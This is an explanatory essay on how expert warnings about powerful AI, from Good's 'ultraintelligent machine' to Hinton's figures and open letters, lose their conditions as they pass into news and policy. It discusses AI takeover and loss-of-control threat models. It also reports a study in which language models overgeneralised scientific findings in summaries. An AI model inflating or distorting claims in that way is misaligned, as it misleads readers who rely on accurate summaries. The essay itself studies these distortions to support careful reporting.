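# How Expert Warnings About Powerful AI Become Political Mandates

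## What an expert warning says and what a political mandate needs

Researchers have warned about powerful artificial intelligence (AI) for nearly as long as there have been computers. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments on the subject. Governments took up the subject much later. They now write rules for AI and fund its development, and politicians who argue for either often cite the researchers' warnings.

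Many people stand between the researcher and the government. Journalists repeat a warning, scientists sign a shorter version, advocates build arguments on it, and legislators turn it into a law or a budget line. The warning can change at any of these steps, so it helps to know what the researcher originally claimed.

Most expert warnings are conditional, meaning they state that a harm may occur if specified circumstances hold. They usually include hedges, which limit how strongly, how widely or when the claim holds ("may", "probably", "unless someone finds a fix"). A political mandate is a binding or funded government decision to do something about a technology.

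### The parts of a warning

A complete warning has six parts, and few warnings are complete. The philosopher David Chalmers comes close in a paper on the "intelligence explosion", a process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. The parts are easy to pick out in the opening pages of Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*:

- The harm. Chalmers lists an end to the human race, an arms race between machines and the power to destroy the planet. (He also lists benefits, among them a cure for all known diseases.)
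- Its probability. He puts the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half. That is the chance of the machine, though, and his introduction has no figure for the harm.
- The condition under which it arises. Superintelligence follows in his argument only "absent defeaters", and a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones, such as a disaster, a lack of will or active prevention.
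- The time span. He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each step beyond it.
- The speaker's confidence. He calls his discussion speculative and promises no knockdown arguments.
- The remedy, if the speaker offers one. Chalmers asks people to think about what forms the explosion might take and whether they can influence the outcome.

Probability and confidence are easy to confuse. Someone who has never seen a particular coin and someone who has tossed it a thousand times may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the second person has much better grounds for the number. A careful expert on a technology that nobody has built yet will admit to being closer to the first person.

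The condition creates a different problem because Chalmers's list of defeaters includes "active prevention." A government that banned the research would therefore remove the circumstances under which his forecast applies. If no catastrophe followed, people who had believed the warning would credit the ban, others would call it a waste, and the outcome alone could not settle who was right.

Many warnings are less specific than this. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) worried that people might come to understand how a machine performed its task only long after it had finished, when criticism would be useless. He compared them to a driver who reacts too late and hits a wall. His sensible remedy was that human understanding should develop at the same pace as the machines' performance, but he didn't say who had to carry it out or by when. A legislator who agreed with him could fund research,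 require a test before sale, or slow the machines down until understanding caught up, and his remedy gives no grounds for choosing between these very different policies. The one-sentence statement on extinction that AI researchers and executives signed in 2023 also includes no responsible party or deadline.

### The parts of a mandate

To issue a mandate, a government has to decide who must do what and by when, and give a reason.

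Political scientists who study rules use a finer version of the first three. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, proposed a syntax for breaking rules, norms and shared strategies into components, and Watkins (2015) lists five of these:

- the "attribute", or whom the statement covers
- the "deontic", or whether those people must, may or must not act
- the "aim", which is the act itself
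- the conditions, such as when and where
- the "or else", which is the penalty

A rule has all five. Without the penalty it is only a norm, and without the "must" as well it is a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that nobody has a duty to follow. In an invented example, a company that trains a very large AI model (attribute) must (deontic) report serious accidents to a regulator (aim) within fifteen days (condition) or pay a fine (or else). A funding programme needs a budget more than a penalty, but someone must still spend the money on a particular purpose by a particular date.

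The grammar does not include a justification, because a rule can bind people who have forgotten the reason for it. But politicians need a reason to get the rule passed, and expert warnings mainly serve to provide one.

Very little else carries over from the warning to the mandate. The harm can serve as the justification, and the remedy, where there is one, can become the action. The time span looks like a date but does a different job: "within centuries" is an estimate of when something may happen, while a statute needs the day on which a duty begins. Nothing in the warning corresponds to the actor. Probability and confidence have no obvious home either, since a legislator who is 60% sure still has to vote for the whole rule or against it. (A review clause, which makes officials re-examine a rule at a set date or on set evidence, can let some of the doubt back in.)

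Somebody therefore has to supply the missing parts, and has a lot of freedom in doing so. The largest choice is between a restraining mandate, which limits, slows, tests or bans a technology, and a building mandate, which funds a technology or speeds it up, often to keep a rival from getting it first, as with the letter about atomic bombs that Albert Einstein signed in 1939.

Warnings about powerful AI can lead people to build it as well as to hold back. One of the most quoted papers in the history of AI contains material that supports both.

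### I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, had been thinking about clever machines for some years before his famous paper. Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one at the level of "the baby Newton". They could then teach that machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought science would develop explosively at that stage.

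The better-known version is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It contains a paragraph that the filmmaker James Barrat discusses at length in a chapter of his book on AI, which the website io9 published as an excerpt. As Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, sets it out, the argument has three steps:

1. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
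2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make ..." to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out the condition.

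In the short version, humanity can stop inventing things once the machine exists, because the machine will do it better. This is a mostly cheerful forecast. It isn't a warning, because it contains no harm and no condition.

With the clause, the promise holds only if the machine is docile. Good didn't say how likely that is or what happens if it isn't, so readers who find human extinction in the sentence are adding it themselves, perhaps reasonably. The sentence does imply that if the machine won't explain how to control it, people will still need at least one more invention, a method of control, and will have to come up with it without the machine's help.

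Barrat takes Good's condition to mean that people won't know how to control the machine and will have to learn it from the machine. But a machine that will explain how to control it is already partly under control. The condition thus assumes a solution to much of the problem, and Good's sentence gives no indication of how anyone would reach it.

The word "need" also gets lost easily. Good wrote about the last invention people need to make, because all goes well afterwards. The title of Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, is much closer to meaning the last invention people ever make, because nobody is left.

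### The opening sentence

Good opens the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In this claim, the danger is that the machine is built late or never.

Someone drafting a mandate would get very different amounts of help from the two sentences:

| What a mandate needs | Good's opening sentence | Good's "last invention" sentence, with its clause |
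|---|---|---|
| Actor | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| Action | Build the machine | None, though one could infer "make sure that it is docile" |
| Date | "Early" | None |
| Justification | Human survival | The machine might not submit to control, which a reader has to infer |

The opening sentence is almost a building mandate, and with an agency and a budget added it could go into a funding bill. The clause about docility could become a restraining mandate, but somebody would have to work out nearly everything else, including what counts as docile, who tests for it, and what happens to a machine that fails. "Build it soon" is plainly a simpler instruction than "build it only if", though I don't think anyone can say from one paper how common this imbalance is.

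Good gave little support for his claim that survival depends on the machines. Barrat, who interviewed Good's friends after his death, connects the claim with the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and with Good's memory of machines that had helped to defeat Germany. This is plausible, but it is Barrat's reconstruction. In a passage that Barrat quotes from the paper, Good wrote only that the machines would create social problems and "might" be able to solve them, along with those caused by "microbes and men".

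Good later turned against the sentence. In 1998 he wrote a short third-person biography of himself for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. In it he suspected that the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared humans to lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. Changing one word reversed the warning, but it did not produce a mandate for restraint. Good identified a harm and its cause but offered no remedy, because he no longer believed that restraint could work.

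### Why a condition goes missing

Barrat complains that writers almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the clause about docility. This slightly overstates how often the clause is omitted, since Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* and *Technological Singularity* (1993), by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, both include it. But the shortened version is easy to find. Chalmers, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* all end the quotation with a full stop after "make" and no ellipsis, so a reader can't see that Good's sentence went on.

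Dropping a condition may be an error, a fair summary or a deliberate choice. Chalmers's omission is arguably a fair summary. He was using Good's argument that machines will design better machines, which doesn't depend on the condition. He also raises the possible end of the human race a few pages later, so his readers still learn about the danger, though not about Good's condition. MIRI researches the dangers of advanced AI, so it had little reason to hide them.

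Good also left out the condition elsewhere in the paper, where he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century and again called it the last invention that man need make. Vinge quotes the two statements one after the other. Good presumably hadn't changed his mind and simply didn't repeat the condition. But anyone who copied only the second statement would be quoting him accurately while passing on an unconditional forecast.

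Error is likely when people copy from copies, because a writer who takes the sentence from a page that already lacks the clause has no reason to suspect a gap. People on both sides also have an obvious motive to cut the quotation deliberately. Someone who wants money to build the machine could stop at "make", and someone who wants a ban could keep the clause but leave out the opening sentence. The printed words look the same whatever the motive was, so a charge of bad faith needs other evidence, such as a draft that still has the clause or a correction that the speaker ignored.

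A mandate can also be right even if the warning behind it was misquoted. Suppose a minister misquotes Good in a speech, and parliament then votes to fund research on controlling advanced machines. If such machines are coming and nobody knows how to control them, the money is well spent. Good did write that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, but none was built, so a government that had planned around his date would have planned badly despite quoting him correctly. An accurate quotation does have one practical advantage for legislators, who can use it to ask the builders whether the machine is docile enough and how they know.

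## How a claim loses its conditions as it is repeated

Anyone can find the clause missing from Good's sentence by comparing a copy with the original, but most changes to a warning are smaller. A writer turns "may" into "will", or attaches a deadline to the wrong event, and the new sentence still looks like a fair report of the old one. Researchers have measured such changes mostly in medicine, where they can count the differences between a journal article, the university's press release and the newspaper story.

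### From conjecture to fact

In *Laboratory Life* (1979) the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described how scientific statements shed their qualifiers. Latour had spent about two years observing scientists at the Salk Institute, a biology laboratory in California, and the two authors sorted the statements that they found there into five types. This is a simplified version with an invented example:

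1. A conjecture: "perhaps hormone A controls the release of hormone B"
2. A tentative claim: "some evidence suggests that A controls B, but more work is needed"
3. A claim with a source attached: "Smith reported that A controls B"
4. A plain assertion: "A controls B"
5. A fact so familiar that specialists no longer bother to state it

Latour and Woolgar called the qualifying words "modalities". A statement moves towards the fifth type when other scientists repeat it without its modality, and it moves back when someone adds one ("Smith claims to have shown that A controls B").

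Dropping qualifiers is mostly how science is supposed to work. No chemist today writes that water "may" contain oxygen. Dropping a qualifier becomes a problem when nobody has gathered any evidence between the cautious version of a claim and the plain one.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, found this problem in a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers stated that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the muscle. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers on the belief in PubMed, a database of medical research, and mapped the 675 citations among them.

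He found that authors tended not to cite the papers that refuted or weakened the belief, and that papers with no data of their own helped to spread it. Some authors also turned a hypothesis into a fact just by citing it as one. Good Authority's *bias in citation networks*, a blog post that reprints his results, reports that the 675 citations formed 220,553 paths that supported the belief. A path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. The number of paths grows quickly because the chains branch. If ten papers each cite the same three reviews, and the reviews all cite one experiment, thirty paths lead back to a single result.

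Other researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies on removing tumours that have spread to the lung. It reports that an article questioning the operation received only two citations, while supporters cited one another constantly. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* covers a larger body of writing, with 2,926 documents on water use alone. It traces each chain of citations to its end and checks whether the last document made the claim and gave a source.

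### Press releases and headlines

A scientist who drops a qualifier is usually writing for other scientists, who can look up the original. Most people learn about research through the news, and many news stories start as press releases.

In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and the 668 resulting news stories. A press release or story counted as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice, made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, or inferred more about humans from research on animals or cells than the article did.

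For causal claims they used a scale much like Latour and Woolgar's. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. So even "might increase" is too strong if the article reported only an association.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated press release | News that exaggerated after an accurate press release |
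|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in these stories was already in the press release, though people tend to blame journalists for it. Sumner and colleagues also note that some of the journal articles probably overstated their results, which would make the true rates of exaggeration higher. But the study is observational, and a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may also oversell it to a reporter. The press release would then be blamed for what the scientist told the reporter.

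There is little evidence that universities get more news coverage by exaggerating, though coverage is the obvious motive. Of the press releases with accurate causal claims, 50% led to at least one news story, compared with 57% of the exaggerated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Caveats didn't seem to put journalists off either. Press releases with a caveat about causation got into the news more often than those without (69% against 51%), but few had one, so that gap could also be due to chance.

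Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, then ran a randomised trial in which the "participants" were 312 press releases from nine British press offices. Just before each release went out, the researchers assigned it at random to one of four groups:

- In the first they suggested bringing the headline and main claim into line with the evidence, with "may" or "is associated with" for correlational studies and a direct causal claim for experiments.
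- In the second they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study design could support a causal conclusion.
- In the third they suggested both changes.
- In the control group they suggested an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices rejected 45 of the 111 proposed statements about cause, and many in the control group already used cautious wording, so the two groups differed less than intended. When Adams and colleagues compared the groups as randomised, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence after a suggested change of wording, against 52% without one, and the main claims barely differed. When they compared press releases by what the final text contained, the figures for headlines were 60% and 32%. The researchers acknowledge that this second comparison is only correlational, because it does not use the randomised groups.

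The trial supports the earlier finding on coverage. Press releases in the groups with suggested rewording got into the news as often as the others, at 55%. When the suggestion was to add a statement, 53% of releases got into the news, compared with 56% without the suggestion. Among releases whose final text contained such a statement, 66% were covered, compared with 52% of the rest. Cutting a caveat makes a press release less accurate and probably doesn't improve its chance of getting into the papers.

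News stories often left out a caveat even when the press release included it. Only 20% of stories based on press releases with a caveat about cause included one, compared with 0% when the press release had none. Reporters put their main claims in the headline and the first two sentences, which leaves little room for a limitation. Headlines are even more likely to omit it, because a sub-editor usually writes them from the reporter's story and may never see the press release.

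Press officers can change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found overstatements in 28% of press releases in 2014 and 13% in 2015, after the widely publicised study of exaggeration by Sumner's group. Other causes or ordinary fluctuation could explain the drop, according to the paper, and the news itself did not improve significantly.

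Many people now ask a chatbot for a summary instead of reading the press release or the news story. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced broader claims than the originals, even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All of those models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but it would be unwise to assume that the problem went away by itself.

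These studies cover health research, where a claim can be checked against the result in the original article. A warning about a technology that nobody has built is harder to check, and advocates, politicians and columnists spread it further than most medical findings spread. Several well-known warnings show what happens to a claim when it is repeated that widely.

### "Twelve years" to save the climate

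In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a report on global warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The phrase "12 years" comes from two statements in the report's summary for policymakers.

One claim is that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued to increase at the current rate. The other describes computer-modelled scenarios in which the world holds warming to 1.5°C or overshoots it only slightly. In these scenarios, net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach zero around 2050.

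The year 2030 was the early end of a range in the IPCC's forecast and a milestone toward a particular target in its scenarios. On the day of publication, the Guardian ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". The 12-year figure was correct, but "catastrophe" had replaced the IPCC's temperature target, and a reader could easily conclude that the catastrophe begins if the world misses the date.

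In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told an audience that the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change. Her warning was still conditional, but it changed the harm that the IPCC report had described. She later said that she had not meant it literally. That spring Myles Allen, a physicist who helped lead the writing of the report's first chapter, objected to the deadline in The Conversation. He wrote that the IPCC had not identified 1.5°C as a cliff edge, and that protesters should stop saying that something globally terrible would happen in 2030.

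The slogan "12 years to act" can also make the problem sound less urgent than it is. Cutting emissions by 45% by 2030 requires starting at once, but a listener could take the slogan to mean that starting in the eleventh year would be soon enough.

In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Green New Deal resolution, a non-binding plan for climate and economic policy that kept more of the detail than the speech did. It called for global emissions cuts of 40% to 60% from 2010 levels by 2030, the middle range of the IPCC's scenarios. It wrongly applied that range to all greenhouse gases, when the IPCC's figure covered only carbon dioxide, but this was a much smaller error than saying the world would end.

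### The "10% chance of extinction"

The best-known number in the debate about AI comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in California. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 it questioned researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and received 352, 738 and 2,778 responses.

In all three surveys, participants assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The later surveys added more direct questions, and different participants answered different versions. The medians were:

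| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome is extremely bad, given such machines | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | – | 5% | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | – | 10% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | – | – | 5% |

The famous 10% figure comes from one wording of the survey question. In 2022, only 162 people answered that version, while 149 answered the version that produced a figure of 5%.

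The two medians are also hard to reconcile. If humans lose control of AI and go extinct, AI advances have caused human extinction, so the second row of the table includes everything in the third. A consistent person could not give the third row the higher probability. Separate groups answered the questions, so no single participant need have been inconsistent, but the gap suggests that mentioning a loss of control raised people's estimates. Some of the gap may be chance.

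In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that the 2022 survey had gone to over 700 academics and researchers, and that half of those surveyed saw a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems. They kept the part about disempowerment, which many others leave out. But they gave the number of people who took the whole survey, while the 10% median came from only 162 of them. They also left out the question's words about human inability to control AI, so their sentence reads like a different question in the survey, which had a median of 5%.

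The 2023 survey had a better summary. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. "Half of AI researchers" is therefore the top of a range. Even the bottom of that range is sobering, and someone who wanted to alarm people could have quoted the range accurately.

The short version, "AI researchers think there is a 10% chance of extinction", also presents the median of widely varying guesses as a shared belief. A median of 10% means that about half the group guessed higher and about half guessed lower. It doesn't show that the group agreed or that its members had good grounds for their numbers.

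### The intelligence-explosion paper of September 2026

Good's intelligence explosion returned to the news on 28 September 2026 with the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. They think years of progress could happen in months or less if AI systems take over the research and development (R&D) that produces better AI systems, and they want governments to prepare for this now.

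The title is a question, and the abstract contains the phrases "preliminary evidence suggests that it could" and "much uncertainty", but the abstract is still slightly firmer than the body. The authors write in the abstract that AI systems are "on track" to take over most AI R&D within a few years, and perhaps all of it. In the body, they expect "much more substantial automation" over that time and write that readers should take full automation seriously. They add that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

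The most dramatic figure in the paper has the most conditions. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation starts from a standard model in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of software quality therefore takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

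The average estimates from three areas of AI research are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This holds only after full automation, and only if the two exponents don't change and computing power and data don't run short. The ratio of λ to β is also very uncertain. An endnote gives 90% credible intervals (ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability, given the model and data) of about 0.7 to 2.1 in one area, 0.4 to 2.7 in another and 1.1 to 3.2 in the last. Two of the intervals extend below 1, where there is no acceleration. Computing power could be decisive, because the limited data suggest that the explosion cannot happen if research experiments must grow in proportion to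 the largest training runs.

Reporters can't fit all of a claim's conditions into a news story, so a fair test of their coverage is whether they kept the word "could".

The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Chan works, published a summary titled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that keeps the phrase "preliminary evidence" and attributes the forecast of full automation to "some experts". So the reporters had an accurate short version to work from.

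Olson's 2026 report for the news site Axios, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, was less careful. Near the top, he writes that the authors claim models which can automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Several paragraphs later, under the label "Reality check", he reports that they consider it far from certain and lists computing constraints and diminishing returns among the possible obstacles. Readers would get roughly the right idea only if they read well past the first few lines.

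Olson's headline has a subtler problem. According to the paper, the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins, but in the headline it may close if AI begins improving itself. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to the same paper, so a reader could reasonably think that the headline's condition has already been met. This makes the warning much more immediate, even though the headline still includes "if" and "may".

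Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) covered the paper the same day for The Next Web, a technology news site, and kept nearly all of its conditions. She uses "could" in her first sentence and describes the forecast that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 as resting on "tentative extrapolations". She also notes that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Without that note, readers might take the paper for an official warning from OpenAI or Anthropic.

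Even careful reports of an estimate by Chan and colleagues left out its assumption about cost. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) that OpenAI alone can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 a model needs for a day of research work, which gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. Olson and Stan both report the figure in millions and mention expert level, but neither mentions the cost. If such systems cost a hundred times more to run, the estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000.

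Translation adds another chance for error. HotNews.ro's Romanian headline, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, means that the "godfathers of AI" are worried that the technology "will" undergo a dangerous explosion. The word "worried" restores some of the doubt, and the article itself uses "could". A week later, by contrast, the Greek site InfoCom included the word "possible" in its headline, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The article describes the explosion as uncertain and cites Axios for the reasons it might not happen. A qualifier that Olson had placed well down his article thus appeared in the Greek headline, so a claim does not always get stronger when it is repeated.

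### Hinton's numbers

Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and is probably the most quoted person on the dangers of AI. Two of his figures circulate widely, and he qualified both.

The older claim is Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. In December 2024, after a BBC radio interview, the Guardian reported it as the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades. In a CBS interview the following spring, Hinton gave the same figure as the chance that AI systems would take over, and called it a wild guess. A takeover need not kill everyone, so the same figure was attached to two different events. In the CBS interview he also compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub that may want to kill its owner when it grows up. Fortune also reported a condition, which was that he thought a takeover more likely if the world kept treating AI as a way to make profits.

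Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave 10% to 20% to account for people he knew who thought the risk was smaller. The figure is therefore a compromise between his view and his colleagues', and people who quote it as a Nobel laureate's considered estimate leave out that he personally believed the risk was higher. Advocates and politicians have used it both as an expert measurement, though it is a poor one, and as an expert's warning.

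The more recent figure is Hinton's deadline for lawmakers to act. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported beforehand that Senator Sanders had arranged the briefing for senators from both parties on 16 September 2026, with Hinton among the speakers. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, relaying an NBC News report, Hinton was asked how long lawmakers had and answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." Separately, he said that many researchers now expected superintelligence in "only a few years". He also told reporters that AI would get out of control "unless we do something".

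Hinton was therefore talking about the time left for passing safeguards. Within days the year had acquired other meanings:

- In Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, it is the time that humans have left to control AI.
- Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* joins two of his remarks into one quotation. In the Turkish text, "maybe a year" comes straight after the sentence about superintelligence arriving within a few years, so it reads as the date of superintelligence. (The same article gives the deadline correctly a few lines earlier.)
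- The English description attached to Mathrubhumi's *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026), a Malayalam article from India, has him warning that AI could bypass human control within a year.

Mint and Cumhuriyet both credit NBC, so they were working from the same account as NDTV Profit when they changed the meaning. None of them invented any wording. As in the mistake about 2030, a deadline for action has become the date of the disaster.

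If superintelligence hasn't arrived by September 2027, critics could cite articles in which Hinton appears to predict that it would. What he told the senators would be much harder to refute, because he meant that later safeguards may come too late, and an uneventful year would neither confirm nor contradict that. Like "twelve years," his phrase "maybe a year" doesn't include a calendar date, so anyone who repeats it in 2027 without giving the original date will imply that lawmakers have more time than he meant.

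Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit that month with an even shorter warning, that AI could kill all humans, as NDTV reported in September 2026. Mathrubhumi opens its article with the uproar over his warning that AI will kill all humans. The change from "could" to "will" may come from the translation. But the version with "will" states only the harm, so a legislator who read nothing else would not know how likely Coxon thought it was or what might prevent it.

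### Scientists who understate

In all of these examples the qualifiers were worth keeping. *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that they always are. It argues that climate scientists tend to underestimate how bad climate change will get.

Researchers who compared earlier projections with later observations found that several important changes, including sea-level rise, were at or beyond the upper end of what scientists had expected. They attribute this to scientific culture. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and they know that colleagues will punish a false alarm more than a missed danger. They therefore check a frightening result more often than a reassuring one and word it more mildly.

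Losing a condition can weaken a warning as well as strengthen it. The IPCC's 2007 report projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century, but the range excluded future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not yet understand these well enough to model them. Anyone who quoted 59 centimetres as an upper limit, without that exclusion, made the danger look smaller than the IPCC had described.

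Brysse and colleagues were writing about climate scientists, who could check their projections against decades of measurements. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. Researchers who warn about AI may be just as reluctant to sound dramatic, and Hinton's habit of giving a lower number than he believes fits that idea. But they may also have taken up the subject because it already frightened them, in which case their estimates would tend to be too high.

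The argument doesn't justify changing "could" to "will" in a headline. If scientists are too cautious, the remedy is a better estimate, with reasons that others can check. A sub-editor can't tell which papers are too cautious. In their trial, Adams and colleagues also held that wording should match the evidence. When a study was a proper experiment, they counted an overly cautious headline as a mismatch too, and suggested a stronger one.

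## How open letters turn many views into one demand

Open letters are harder to check than headlines. A reader can look up the original to see whether a headline has dropped a "could", but most of the simplifying in an open letter happens before publication. The organisers write a text, the people they approach sign it or refuse, and those who sign mostly keep their reservations to themselves, so the public sees one text and the number of signatories.

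Suppose 100 researchers disagree about slowing down AI. Ten want a ban, 30 want a slowdown now, 40 want governments to prepare for a slowdown in case it becomes necessary, and 20 want none of these. If each researcher signs any letter that demands no more than they want, a letter demanding a ban gets 10 signatures, a letter demanding a slowdown gets 40, and a letter demanding preparation gets 80. Organisers who want the most signatures will choose the letter about preparation. Readers can conclude that 80 researchers want at least preparation, but they can't see that half of them want a slowdown now or a ban.

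Real people are less strict than this. Some sign a demand stronger than their own view because they like its general direction or want the publicity, so the number of signatures exaggerates support for it. AI letters have produced gaps of both kinds.

### Four letters about AI

| Letter | What the signers ask for | Condition | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and governments step in if they won't | The pause starts at once and lasts at least six months | More than 1,100 people at first, including Elon Musk and many academics |
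| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world makes the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | None | More than 350 researchers and executives at first |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | The ban stays until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | More than 700 people at first, including Nobel laureates and celebrities |
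| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government supports an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | Work on the tools starts now, and their use depends on future need | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies on the first day |

Leaving out the condition changes each demand differently. The 2025 statement called for a ban "not lifted before" there was scientific consensus and public support. If a reporter leaves that out, the ban sounds permanent. (The condition is vague anyway, since nobody is responsible for deciding when the consensus is broad enough.) In the 2026 letter, the condition has to be met before a slowdown begins, so leaving it out turns a request to prepare into a request to slow down.

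The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, but its main sentence, in bold type, held that companies should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Reaching that standard could take much longer than six months. *Pause Advocacy*, an online overview of such campaigns, nonetheless treats the 2025 statement as an escalation from a temporary pause, and Fortune (2023) called the letter's demand a six-month ban. Fortune's reporter also pointed out that the letter didn't define the "power" of a model, so a company that wanted to comply could not have been sure which projects to stop.

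The extinction statement is 22 words long and proposes no policy. A researcher who wanted to ban advanced AI could sign it, and so could the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were trying to build it. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised it, said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help. Readers could conclude that the signers took the risk of extinction seriously, but could not tell what any of them wanted a government to do about it.

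### What the signers of the pause letter wanted

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed for a course paper titled *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected to MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed through interviews or questionnaires, 21 of them in person or on a call.

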